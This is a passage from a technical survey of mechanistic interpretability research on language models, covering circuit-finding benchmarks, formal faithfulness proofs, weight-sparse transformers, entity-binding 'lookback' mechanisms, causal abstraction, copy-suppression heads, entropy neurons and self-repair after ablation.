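The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), addresses the measurement problem by fixing the tasks, ablations and scoring used to compare circuit-finding methods. Its tasks include IOI, and its models have up to 8 billion parameters. It scores each method over a range of circuit sizes, so the result does not depend on one cutoff. It also scores how well a circuit performs separately from how closely it matches the model, so a circuit with 130% of the model's performance does not count as better than a perfect match. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the best average results on MIB come from EAP-IG-inputs, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection instead of ablating each in turn. A high score on MIB does not guarantee that a circuit is the right one, and a method that does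 well under MIB's ablations may do less well under others.

Ordinary faithfulness tests check a finite list of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove faithfulness for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a fixed tolerance throughout the region. A second guarantee addresses the complaint of Miller and colleagues more directly. It holds the input fixed and proves that the circuit remains faithful for any values the rest of the network could take on inputs from the region, so nobody has to choose whether to replace those values with zeros, averages or samples.

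They also distinguish several meanings of "minimal", using a toy network whose six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ is XOR. The output is the XOR of all six, which equals $x_2$. The first three components together give the right output, and removing any one of them breaks it, so a search that tries only single removals would stop there. But removing both the second and third leaves the first, which gives the right output alone. The second and fourth components also give $x_2$ as a pair, and no smaller part of that pair does. The smallest possible circuit is the first component alone. Their exhaustive one-at-a-time search guarantees only that no single component can be removed from the circuit without breaking it. The number of checks it needs can grow with the square of the network's size. Stronger forms of minimality require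 other algorithms.

The experiments used standard image-recognition networks from the verification literature, not language models. Very small changes to the input could make a circuit unfaithful even if it had passed sampling-based tests of faithfulness. A proof of this kind applies only to the chosen region and tolerance, and a different circuit may have an equally good proof, as the toy example shows.

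The third response is to change the network. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with nearly all weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, November 2025). Barez and colleagues class weight-sparse training as interpretability by design. Gao and colleagues then pruned the model separately for each of a set of simple tasks on Python code, replacing whatever they removed with its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same general prediction error.

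One of the tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second as its value, to copy the type to the end of the string. This circuit is small enough that a person can follow every connection. That is not possible for the IOI circuit, where each of the 26 heads is a set of large matrices. To pass the researchers' tests, a circuit must do its task with everything else ablated, and the full model must fail at the task when the circuit is ablated.

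Circuits in sparse models still depend on mean ablation, and sparse models predict text less well than ordinary models of the same size. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 Small has. The method also explains only models trained to be sparse. To explain a dense model that people already use, researchers would have to link it to a sparse one, and Gao and colleagues report early attempts to do this.

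## How models look up which fact belongs to which entity

The steps of the IOI circuit are more certain than the list of heads. Another way to build a causal model is to start from the steps. Researchers write down an algorithm with named variables, work out what should happen when one variable takes a different value, and look for places in the network that behave like those variables. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to short stories about who put what where.

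In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains. Psychologists use similar stories to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. But much of the task is tracking which character, container and drink belong together: Bob with the bottle and the beer, and Carla with the cup and the coffee.

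### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

The framework for this kind of test is *causal abstraction*, which Atticus Geiger, one of the researchers on the lookback paper, developed for neural networks with various colleagues. It compares a network $L$ with a simpler algorithm $H$. An alignment assigns each variable $A$ of the algorithm to some part $F_A$ of the network's activations, such as the residual stream at one token or a subspace of it. The experimenter takes an original input $o$ and a second, counterfactual input $c$, and makes the same swap in both systems. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network, under that alignment, if the outputs agree for every such swap:

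$$\text{output}\left(L_{F_A \leftarrow F_A(c)}(o)\right) = \text{output}\left(H_{A \leftarrow A(c)}(o)\right).$$

The left side is ordinary activation patching, and the right side is the algorithm's output when the variable is overwritten. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of input pairs for which the two sides match.

Faithfulness concerns the model's normal behaviour, while IIA measures how often an intervention changes the output to the specific new answer the algorithm predicts. A network can do a task perfectly and still have a low IIA for a given algorithm if it solves the task another way.

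### Pointers, addresses and payloads

The algorithm that Prakash and colleagues proposed begins by giving each character, container and drink an *ordering ID* that marks it as the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are number 1, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are number 2.

A *lookback* then copies a label to two places. One copy, the *address*, goes to an earlier token and sits beside the information worth fetching, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the later token where the model needs that information. An attention head at the later token computes its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. The matching address draws the head's attention, and the head's OV matrix copies the payload forward. The algorithm uses two lookbacks in a row:

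1. The *binding lookback* finds the right drink's number. The token "beer" holds the address (character 1, container 1) and the payload "drink 1", while "coffee" holds (character 2, container 2) and "drink 2". A question about Carla and the cup produces the pointer (character 2, container 2), which fetches "drink 2".
2. The *answer lookback* turns the number into a word. "Drink 2" now acts as a pointer, matches the label at "coffee", and fetches the word itself.

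A question about Bob and the cup produces the pointer (character 1, container 2), which matches neither address. The right answer is then "unknown", although the published pseudocode has no branch for this case.

Induction heads work similarly, but there an earlier head copies a label only to the token that the induction head attends to. A lookback needs the label both at that token and at the token attending to it. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training might lead to lookbacks because the story comes before the question, so labelling everything and retrieving one item later takes less computation than working out every possible answer in advance.

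### Two stories and one swap

The clearest evidence comes from pairs of stories like these:

| | Original story | Counterfactual story |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with tea |
| Second sentence | Carla fills a cup with coffee | Bob fills a bottle with water |
| Question | What does Carla believe the cup contains? | The same |
| Pointer for the answer | drink 2 | drink 1 |
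| Payload for the answer | "coffee" | "tea" |

Each prompt ends with a colon, after which the model gives its answer. The researchers copied the residual stream at that colon from the counterfactual run into the original run, one layer at a time. If the copied vector contains the payload, the model should answer "tea". If it contains only the pointer, the model should look up drink 1 in the original story and answer "beer".

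When the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52, Llama-3-70B-Instruct consistently answered "beer", which neither story produces by itself. The patch cannot have carried "beer" across, because the counterfactual story doesn't contain it. When they patched layers beyond 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs. It apparently replaces the number with the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

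One weakness is that in a story with two drinks, a signal meaning "switch to the other drink" would give the same result as one meaning "the first drink". The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the experiments in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with three characters, three containers and three drinks, and they report finding the same mechanism.

### The earlier steps

To test the binding lookback, the researchers used a counterfactual story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the vectors at the same words in the reversed story, which changed only the words' labels. At layers 33 to 38, this changed the answer to the other drink, as it should if those vectors hold the addresses and payloads.

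The next test changed the labels where they originate, at the characters and containers. The algorithm predicts that this alone should have no effect, because the address and the pointer come from the same source and still match. If the experimenter also freezes the vectors at the drinks, only the pointer changes, and the model should fetch the wrong drink. Both predictions held, the second at layers 20 to 34. The same patch therefore has an effect only when the vectors at the drinks are frozen, which would be hard to explain without two copies of the label.

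A third lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which change the right answer from "unknown" to "coffee". Patching this sentence from a story with the opposite visibility worked at layers 10 to 23, while patching the question and everything after it worked only beyond layer 31. Patching both places worked at every layer from 10 onwards, including the layers between those ranges, where neither patch was enough alone. A mismatch between an address and a pointer would produce this gap. Experiments that blocked attention between sentences suggest that the third lookback fetches the observed character's ordering ID, but the researchers call this speculation.

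They chose three models that could do the task in the first place. These accuracies are averages over ten runs of 100 stories, and the last two rows show how smaller models compare:

| Model | Neither character sees the other | Story specifies who sees whom |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
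| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |

The intervention experiments used only stories that the model answered correctly, so they don't explain the models' errors. None of the three main models could reliably handle the visibility sentences in stories with three sets of characters, containers and drinks, so the third lookback was not tested with more than two characters. Preliminary experiments on BigToM, a more varied set of stories about beliefs, gave similar results at similar layers, but the subspaces that held the pointer were quite different from those in the restaurant stories. The models may therefore use the same algorithm for different kinds of stories, but in different subspaces.

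### Heads that find what is in a box

A related task uses boxes instead of beliefs. The text lists the contents of seven boxes ("the apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1") and ends with "Box 1 contains the". Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, traced the heads responsible in CodeLlama-13B with path patching. They found four groups, which they labelled as Prakash and others had done in a 2024 paper on the same kind of task:

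- Group D acts at the first mention of the box and collects the position of the object that belongs in it.
- Group C acts at the box number in the question, attends to the earlier mention and picks up that position.
- Group B acts at the last token and copies the position from the box number in the question.
- Group A, in later layers, uses the position to attend to the object and raises its logit.

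Group A performs what the lookback account calls the answer lookback. In both tasks, the late heads receive a position and use it to fetch the word. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers in a similar way in the IOI circuit, where position mattered more than the name. The position is stored at the box number here and at the drink in the restaurant stories, probably because each is the last word of its phrase and a token can only collect information from what precedes it.

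Tang and colleagues then added sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and traced the heads for the new object. Groups A and B overlapped noticeably with those for the original contents, while Groups C and D shared few heads. Yet when the researchers patched one circuit's heads with the other's, one group at a time, patching Group D preserved the right answers best. The two circuits also passed positions through equivalent subspaces, since a subspace fitted to the original objects worked just as well for the added ones. Comparing only the lists of heads would have understated how similar the mechanisms are.

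### When the contents change

In the stories described so far, every fact stays true after the model reads it. Tang and colleagues mainly studied facts that change, using instructions to put objects into boxes, remove them, or move them from one box to another. A model could keep a record of what is in each box and update it after every sentence, or it could wait for the question and then gather what it needs from the whole text.

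They tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the residual stream at the final "the". Probes trained to recover which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% by chance. Accuracy reached nearly 90%, with chance at 50%, when probes were trained to recover only whether an object was in the box being asked about. The running state of a box couldn't be recovered from the sentences that changed it either.

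If the model applied the changes in order at the last token, over successive layers, earlier states of the box should be easiest to read in earlier layers, but they were not. Tang and colleagues conclude that these models collect the relevant mentions in parallel once the question is clear, rather than updating a state. But a failed linear probe shows only that the information isn't available in linear form where the researchers looked, so a record in some other form remains possible.

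This strategy has trouble with removal. When the text includes "Remove the jar from Box 2", the logits of most objects in the text rise, but the jar's rises less, so it falls behind the others. A weaker version of this happens even when the question is about another box. The researchers trained further probes to read whether each object was present, absent or removed, and found a "remove tag" at both the object and the box number. Erasing the tag at the object, in early layers, made the model name the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number had no such effect. The tag that the model uses therefore marks the jar as removed but doesn't record which box it was removed from.

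The original dataset could not reveal this, because each object exists in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which forgetting the box should cause errors, with 300 examples of each, and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out:

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a hat from a box that never held it; the hat is in another box | 84% | 49% |
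| Removes a pill from one box while another box also holds a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Removes a peach, then puts a peach into a box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best single layer corrected between 59% and 74% of the errors in the first two rows. Predicting this correction is a stronger test than Wang and colleagues' prediction about repeated names, because it is harder to think of without knowing the mechanism. But erasing the tag mostly failed to correct errors in the third row for the larger model, which must somehow take the order of events into account. The researchers also looked for the circuit that converts the tag into a lower rank but did not find it.

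### Fitting any algorithm to any network

All of this depends on how freely researchers may choose the alignment. Networks rarely store information in single neurons, so a common method, *distributed alignment search*, transforms the activations with an invertible function $\phi$, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. Researchers train $\phi$ to make the network's output match the algorithm's after each swap. They usually allow only linear functions, such as rotations, because they assume that networks store features as directions.

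The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without it, one can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct, and every possible output must be reachable from some setting of each layer. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. A sufficiently complicated $\phi$ can then work like a lookup table that identifies which inputs the swapped values came from and converts the combination into an activation that happens to produce the required answer.

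Sutter and colleagues also found such functions in practice, by training them. For the IOI task, they used an algorithm with one variable, whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear $\phi$, they reached 100% IIA on Pythia models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the trained $\phi$, not the network. In a small network that decides whether the items match in both of two pairs or in neither, linear maps showed the relevant variables fading by the third layer. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared.

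The best reply comes from the same paper, where the non-linear map for IOI failed on names that were not in the training set. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for the inputs one has, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the existence proof as a form of extreme overfitting. In one of their experiments, training did not find a good map even though the theorem guarantees that one exists, probably because their $\phi$ was too small. Requiring an alignment to work on new names would therefore exclude many empty alignments. It would not determine how complicated a genuine alignment may be, and the researchers have no principled answer to that. In their largest model, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly together with the model's ability to do the task. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but the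 researchers could not turn this intuition into an argument.

This concern applies less to the lookback experiments, because their main version swaps the whole residual stream at a token and uses no trained map that could introduce the algorithm. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Prakash and colleagues also searched for smaller subspaces, but there the training only chooses among directions computed from the activations. The change of subspaces on BigToM is a reason to be more careful about the subspace results.

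### Directions that are normally inactive

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching even a single direction can mislead, because the patch can change the output as if the direction held a feature that the component doesn't normally use.

Suppose that a component's activation has two coordinates, $(u, w)$, and that later layers read only $w$. Prompt A gives $(1, 0)$ and prompt B gives $(-1, 0)$. The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts but affects nothing, and the second could affect the output but never varies. Copying the whole activation from A to B changes nothing downstream. Now patch only along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the two activations' projections on $v$:

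$$(-1, 0) + (p_A - p_B)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it doesn't have on either prompt, and the output changes. The difference in $u$ has changed $w$ because $v$ mixes them. A search that selects for any effect on the output will easily find such a direction.

Makelov and colleagues found this problem in the IOI task. Distributed alignment search produced a direction in one MLP layer that appeared to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. MLP layers are vulnerable because their output matrices discard many directions, and these can serve as $u$. The researchers think the residual stream is less prone to the problem, and they found a direction there for the same information that also passed further tests of its role in the circuit. Editing a fact in a model's weights can work even in layers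 that don't seem to store it, and they suggest this may be because the edit activates a similar dormant pathway.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also satisfy it. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but grant that the examples have helped the field.

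Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same numbers. In the example above, both diagonals could also be said to carry the feature, with effects on the output that normally cancel. On this reading, the patch reveals something real by changing one half of a balanced pair. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair. On either reading, the direction does not explain the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, where the component's net effect is zero.

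A simple precaution is to patch the whole component as well as the direction. If only the direction has an effect, something like the diagonal is a likely cause. Prakash and colleagues ran both patches in the residual stream for the answer pointer and payload in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the results agreed.

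## Components that hold a prediction back

The IOI circuit's negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and concluded that its main role is to lower the logits of words that earlier layers are about to copy from the context, which is often useful outside the IOI task.

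### From "love" to "war"

Their standard example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The head acts in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers copy "love" forward, so by layer 10 the residual stream at "and" already favours "love" as the next word.
2. Head 10.7 computes its query from that stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
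3. The head's OV matrix turns what it reads into a vector that points against the unembedding of "love". This lowers the logit of "love" and gives "war" a better chance.

The researchers read the stream's intermediate predictions with the *logit lens*, which applies the final unembedding to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. They examined the 5% of predictions where ablating the head did the most damage, which account for half of the head's total benefit. In 80% of a sample of these, a word from the context was among the top ten logit-lens predictions at layer 10, the two words the head attended to most, and the ten words whose logits the head lowered most. In one case the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head lowers the logit of a third "Adobe", which makes "passwords" more likely.

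### Evidence from the weights

Examples could be unrepresentative, so the group also tested the idea on the whole vocabulary using only the weights. Write $u_t$ for the unembedding column of token $t$, and $e_s$ for the vector that represents token $s$ after the first MLP block, which in GPT-2 Small does much of the work of an embedding. Two scores then describe the head:

$$\text{OV}(s,t) = e_s W_{OV}\, u_t, \qquad \text{QK}(t,s) = u_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_s^{\top}.$$

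The $\text{OV}$ term is the change in the logit of $t$ when the head attends to $s$. The $\text{QK}$ term is how strongly the head attends to $s$ when the stream favours $t$. If the head suppresses copying, $\text{OV}(s,s)$ should be very negative and $\text{QK}(t,t)$ should be large.

For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, where the head attends to several tokens at once, the figure was 78.2%. In the head's QK circuit, the strongest match for a favoured token was that same token in 95.7% of cases.

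McDougall and colleagues tested whether the QK result could come from a head that simply attends from a word to earlier copies of that word. Such a head might also score well because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. When they put the current word, $e_t$, in the query instead of the predicted word, $u_t$, the match was much weaker, so the head responds to what the model is about to output and not just to what it has read.

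### What the 76.9% measures

The paper's headline claim is that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what head 10.7 does. To get this number, the researchers removed everything from the head except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect survived. Of the vectors that the head adds up, one for each token it attends to, they kept only those from the 5% of context tokens that the stream favoured most, and replaced the others with averages. From each vector they kept, they retained only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. The share explained is

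$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{reduced}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{ablated}}},$$

where $\overline{D}_{\text{reduced}}$ is the average KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the reduced head, and $\overline{D}_{\text{ablated}}$ is the same quantity when the whole head's output is replaced by its mean.

Both ablations change only what the head adds directly to the logits, not its effect on later layers. This restriction is reasonable because the direct route carries most of the head's effect on the loss. The 76.9% figure is an average over text, not the share of cases in which the head suppresses copying. In the 1% of cases where the head matters most, the figure was 88.1%.

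Similar ablations recovered more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a fairly high score does not by itself identify a copy-suppressing head, although head 10.7 scored highest. The test also leaves the head's attention weights unchanged, so it provides evidence about what the head writes but little about why it attends where it does. Recomputing the attention using only the direction of the predicted token recovered just 25% of the effect. Including related words, such as plurals, and fitting two constants for every token raised this to 61%.

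### Loss and calibration

The reduced head preserves 82% of the full head's average benefit to the loss, but 45% if one counts the size of every change in loss, whether good or bad. The full head raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it on, and it is useful overall because the benefits are larger. Most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 Small also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens.

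McDougall and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Most heads make the output more concentrated on a few tokens and more overconfident. Head 10.7 reduces both effects more than any other head. They write that removing it pushes the model from overconfident to underconfident, but removing a head that lowers overconfidence should do the opposite, so they probably swapped the two words.

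Such heads may form because they improve calibration, or the improvement may be only a by-product. The group also suggests that they may have formed during training to correct crude copying, or to counteract a tendency to repeat the current word that may come from using one embedding matrix for both input and output. Shared embeddings cannot be the full explanation, because Pythia models have separate matrices and still show copy suppression, though it is weaker.

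### Why the head looked harmful in earlier work

In an IOI sentence, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", so the negative heads attend back to that name and lower its logit, though not enough to change the answer. Copying a name is always correct in this task, so a head that discourages copying always looks harmful. The name movers control the negative heads almost completely, so removing a name mover leaves the negative heads less to suppress. This is one source of the self-repair discussed in the next section.

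Olsson and colleagues had found another kind of negative head in large models. These "anti-induction" heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token, as induction heads do, but then lower the logit of the token that followed it. McDougall and colleagues suspected that these heads were also doing copy suppression, in this case of a prediction made by induction heads. They scored heads in several models on IOI sentences and on repeated random tokens. Heads that suppressed the answer in one task tended to suppress it in the other, and head 10.7 ranked first in GPT-2 Small on both. Random tokens have no names or grammar, so 10.7 cannot be specific to indirect objects.

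### Lowering confidence without choosing a token

Copy suppression acts on particular tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons that lower confidence across the entire vocabulary. These *entropy neurons* are in the last MLP block and have unusually large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits.

The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small shrinks about a dozen directions in its 768-dimensional input space almost to zero, and entropy neurons write nearly all of their output into those directions. But just before the unembedding, the final normalisation divides the whole stream by a measure of its size, so a neuron that makes the stream larger shrinks everything else in it. If the stream has length 10 and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 17.3, the new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 17.3^2} \approx 20$, and every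 logit is halved.

With three candidate words, the two mechanisms have quite different results:

| Intervention | Logits of "love", "war", "peace" | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 4, 2 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |
| Halve every logit | 3, 2, 1 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| Subtract 3 from "love" only | 3, 4, 2 | 24.5%, 66.5%, 9.0% |

Halving the logits hedges the prediction without changing the ranking of the words, whereas suppressing "love" puts "war" first. Halving raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 nats if "love" is right and lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if "peace" is right. If those were the only two possible outcomes, halving would lower the average loss when "love" was wrong more than about 13% of the time.

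Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by ablating neurons twice, once normally and once with the normalisation scale held at its original value. Holding the scale fixed did not significantly change the effect of ablating 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and nearly all of it in some cases. Direct logit attribution attributes almost no effect to these neurons, and the common practice of treating the scale as a constant hides what they do. The researchers found entropy neurons in five model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

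They also tested the neurons on repeated text, giving GPT-2 Small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, so that induction heads make the second half easy to predict. One neuron, 11.2378, became much more active in the second half. When the researchers capped it at its average activation from the first half, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Disabling induction head 5.1 clearly reduced the neuron's activation, and disabling 5.5 and 6.9 as well brought it close to its level on text without repetition. Other entropy neurons changed in the opposite direction, and capping them slightly raised the entropy, so not all entropy neurons make the model less confident.

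Stolfo and colleagues found another kind of neuron, which shifts the model's output distribution towards or away from the frequencies of tokens in the training text. These frequencies are the best prediction when the context doesn't help predict the next token. One such neuron in Pythia 410M moves the output closer to them by lowering the probability of common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts those tokens more often than they occur.

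### Copying comes first in training

If suppression exists to correct copying, copying should appear earlier in training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found this order in three Pythia models on the IOI task. For a period early in training, the models tended to predict the repeated name, "John", instead of the correct one. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model was right only 32% of the time, worse than chance, even though its general prediction error kept falling.

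The researchers first identified heads that seemed to cause the error, then tested them on separate prompts. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages from sentences in which no name repeats weakened the preference for "John" in every model. When the researchers changed only the name that the heads read at the first mention, the heads' output moved towards the new name, which showed that the heads were copying the name they read.

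Next they took the finished models, found the head that did most to support the right answer by lowering the repeated name, and traced it back through training. At the worst point it was almost inactive. They also transplanted the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged:

| Pythia model | Head's attention to the repeated name, worst point | Same, end of training | Logit difference, worst point | After transplant | Share of total improvement |
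|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.9% | 93.4% | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35% |
| 410M | 6.2% | 33.6% | −0.70 | +1.88 | 68% |
| 1B | 1.4% | 52.7% | −0.54 | +0.98 | 41% |

The transplanted head reversed the model's average preference at all three sizes, which is strong evidence that weak suppression was part of the problem. Copying also came before suppression in two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why. Suppression may be useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the order may depend on the training data.

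It is also uncertain whether these heads do the same thing as head 10.7. They lower the repeated name's score, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 Medium, whereas 10.7 lowers the correct name's. Copy suppression could explain both, since it would act on whichever name earlier layers predict. Testing this would require changing the earlier prediction and checking whether the head's attention follows it, which the paper's main experiments do not do.

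### Opposition and lost support

A token can lose to another even if no component suppresses it, because its own support weakens or the other token gains more. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found this with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight recent models gave the same answer to the negated question, here "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of the cases where they had answered the ordinary question correctly. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

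Yoon and colleagues traced the mechanism in smaller open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. Some heads normally attend to "Spain" and retrieve "Madrid". When the question contains "not", they attend to "Spain" less and so support "Madrid" less. Other heads promote the general category of cities, and certain MLP neurons promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". The researchers call the first change suppression, but it differs from copy suppression because the heads add less to the score for "Madrid" rather than actively lowering it.

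One study attributes failures to a correction that is too weak. In one head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the answer. The study's interventions suggest that retrieval is the smaller part of the problem. Removing what the selected heads still retrieved changed only about 5% of the failed answers, while doubling the shift in the selected neurons changed 41%.

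Adding up the negative contributions to a logit can mislead in another way. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) calculated how much each MLP neuron and each attention channel (one of the dimensions of a head's output) adds to the logit of the predicted token. Across 18 models, there were typically about 7 units of contribution against the predicted token for every 8 in its favour, which made the opposing contributions seven times as large as the net contribution.

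Oskin looked for circuits that specifically hold down a rival token and found none. He compared pairs of texts that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. In at least 95% of pairs, the losing token had positive net support and lost because the winning token had more. Removing the eight components that did most to lower the losing token made it win in 8% to 26% of pairs, but the same was true of any other token. Oskin attributes most of the opposing contributions to the routine work of carrying information between layers.

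His result limits how common targeted suppression can be, but it doesn't contradict the evidence on head 10.7. He did not choose pairs in which the losing token was about to be copied, and half of that head's benefit comes from 5% of predictions. He also counted single channels. Each head in GPT-2 Small has 64 of them, so an effect spread over a whole head could be hard to see in any one channel.

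### Whether this is regulation

In IOI sentences, head 10.7 meets the earlier definition of a regulator because its suppression depends on what the name movers write. Neuron 11.2378 arguably meets it too, since it responds to induction heads and reduces the confidence they produce. Most of Oskin's opposing contributions do not meet it, because a negative contribution is not evidence of a response.

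The case for head 10.7 would be stronger with a measurement of how its suppression varies with the strength of the prediction. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain precisely when the head acts or how strongly. Their IOI experiments mainly compare intact name movers with ablated ones, which shows that the head responds but not whether it suppresses twice as much when the prediction is twice as strong.

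Neither component receives the final output. Head 10.7 responds to the prediction as it stands after layer 9, and later components can still change it. Head 11.10 receives 10.7's output and suppresses a token less if 10.7 has already suppressed it. This regulation is feedforward, not a correction loop, because nothing returns from 11.10 to 10.7. Training compared predictions with the true next word to set the weights, but the finished model makes no such comparison, so 10.7 receives no signal when it has suppressed the right answer.

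Negation is the weakest candidate for a regulator. A good regulator would push harder against a stronger prediction, but Yoon and colleagues found that, under negation, models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. They therefore trained Gemma 3 12B to correct its original answer more strongly the more confident it had been. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on questions like those used in training, and from 47% to 85% on five other benchmarks. These figures measure only the model's answers, and a component whose output scales with confidence is just one mechanism that could produce them.

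## Why other components seem to take over when one is removed

GPT-2 Small separates the two names in the IOI task almost as well without its three name movers as with them. Researchers call this *self-repair*, because later components change their outputs after an ablation and offset part of its effect. This is a serious problem when researchers judge components by ablating them, since an important component can look useless if later components compensate for its removal.

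Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their own IOI prompts, removing the name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by just 0.28. When they also removed the eight backup name movers, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects. Ablating these heads one at a time therefore understates their combined effect.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly turns off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. McDougall and colleagues estimated that copy suppression, which weakens when the name movers are removed, explains 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task. More than half remains unexplained, even though the task is narrow and researchers understand it unusually well.

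### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they applied resample ablation to every attention and MLP layer, one at a time.

They measured each layer's direct and total effect on the logit of the model's top answer. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since an ablation removes what the layer writes and may also break later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. To find out why, the group calculated the direct effect of every later layer twice, once in the intact model and once after the ablation, and added up the changes:

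$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later layers } l} \left[\text{DE}_{\text{ablated}}(l) - \text{DE}_{\text{intact}}(l)\right].$$

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Several later MLP layers also lowered the answer's logit less than before the ablation. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was roughly proportional to the ablated layer's direct effect, most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance.

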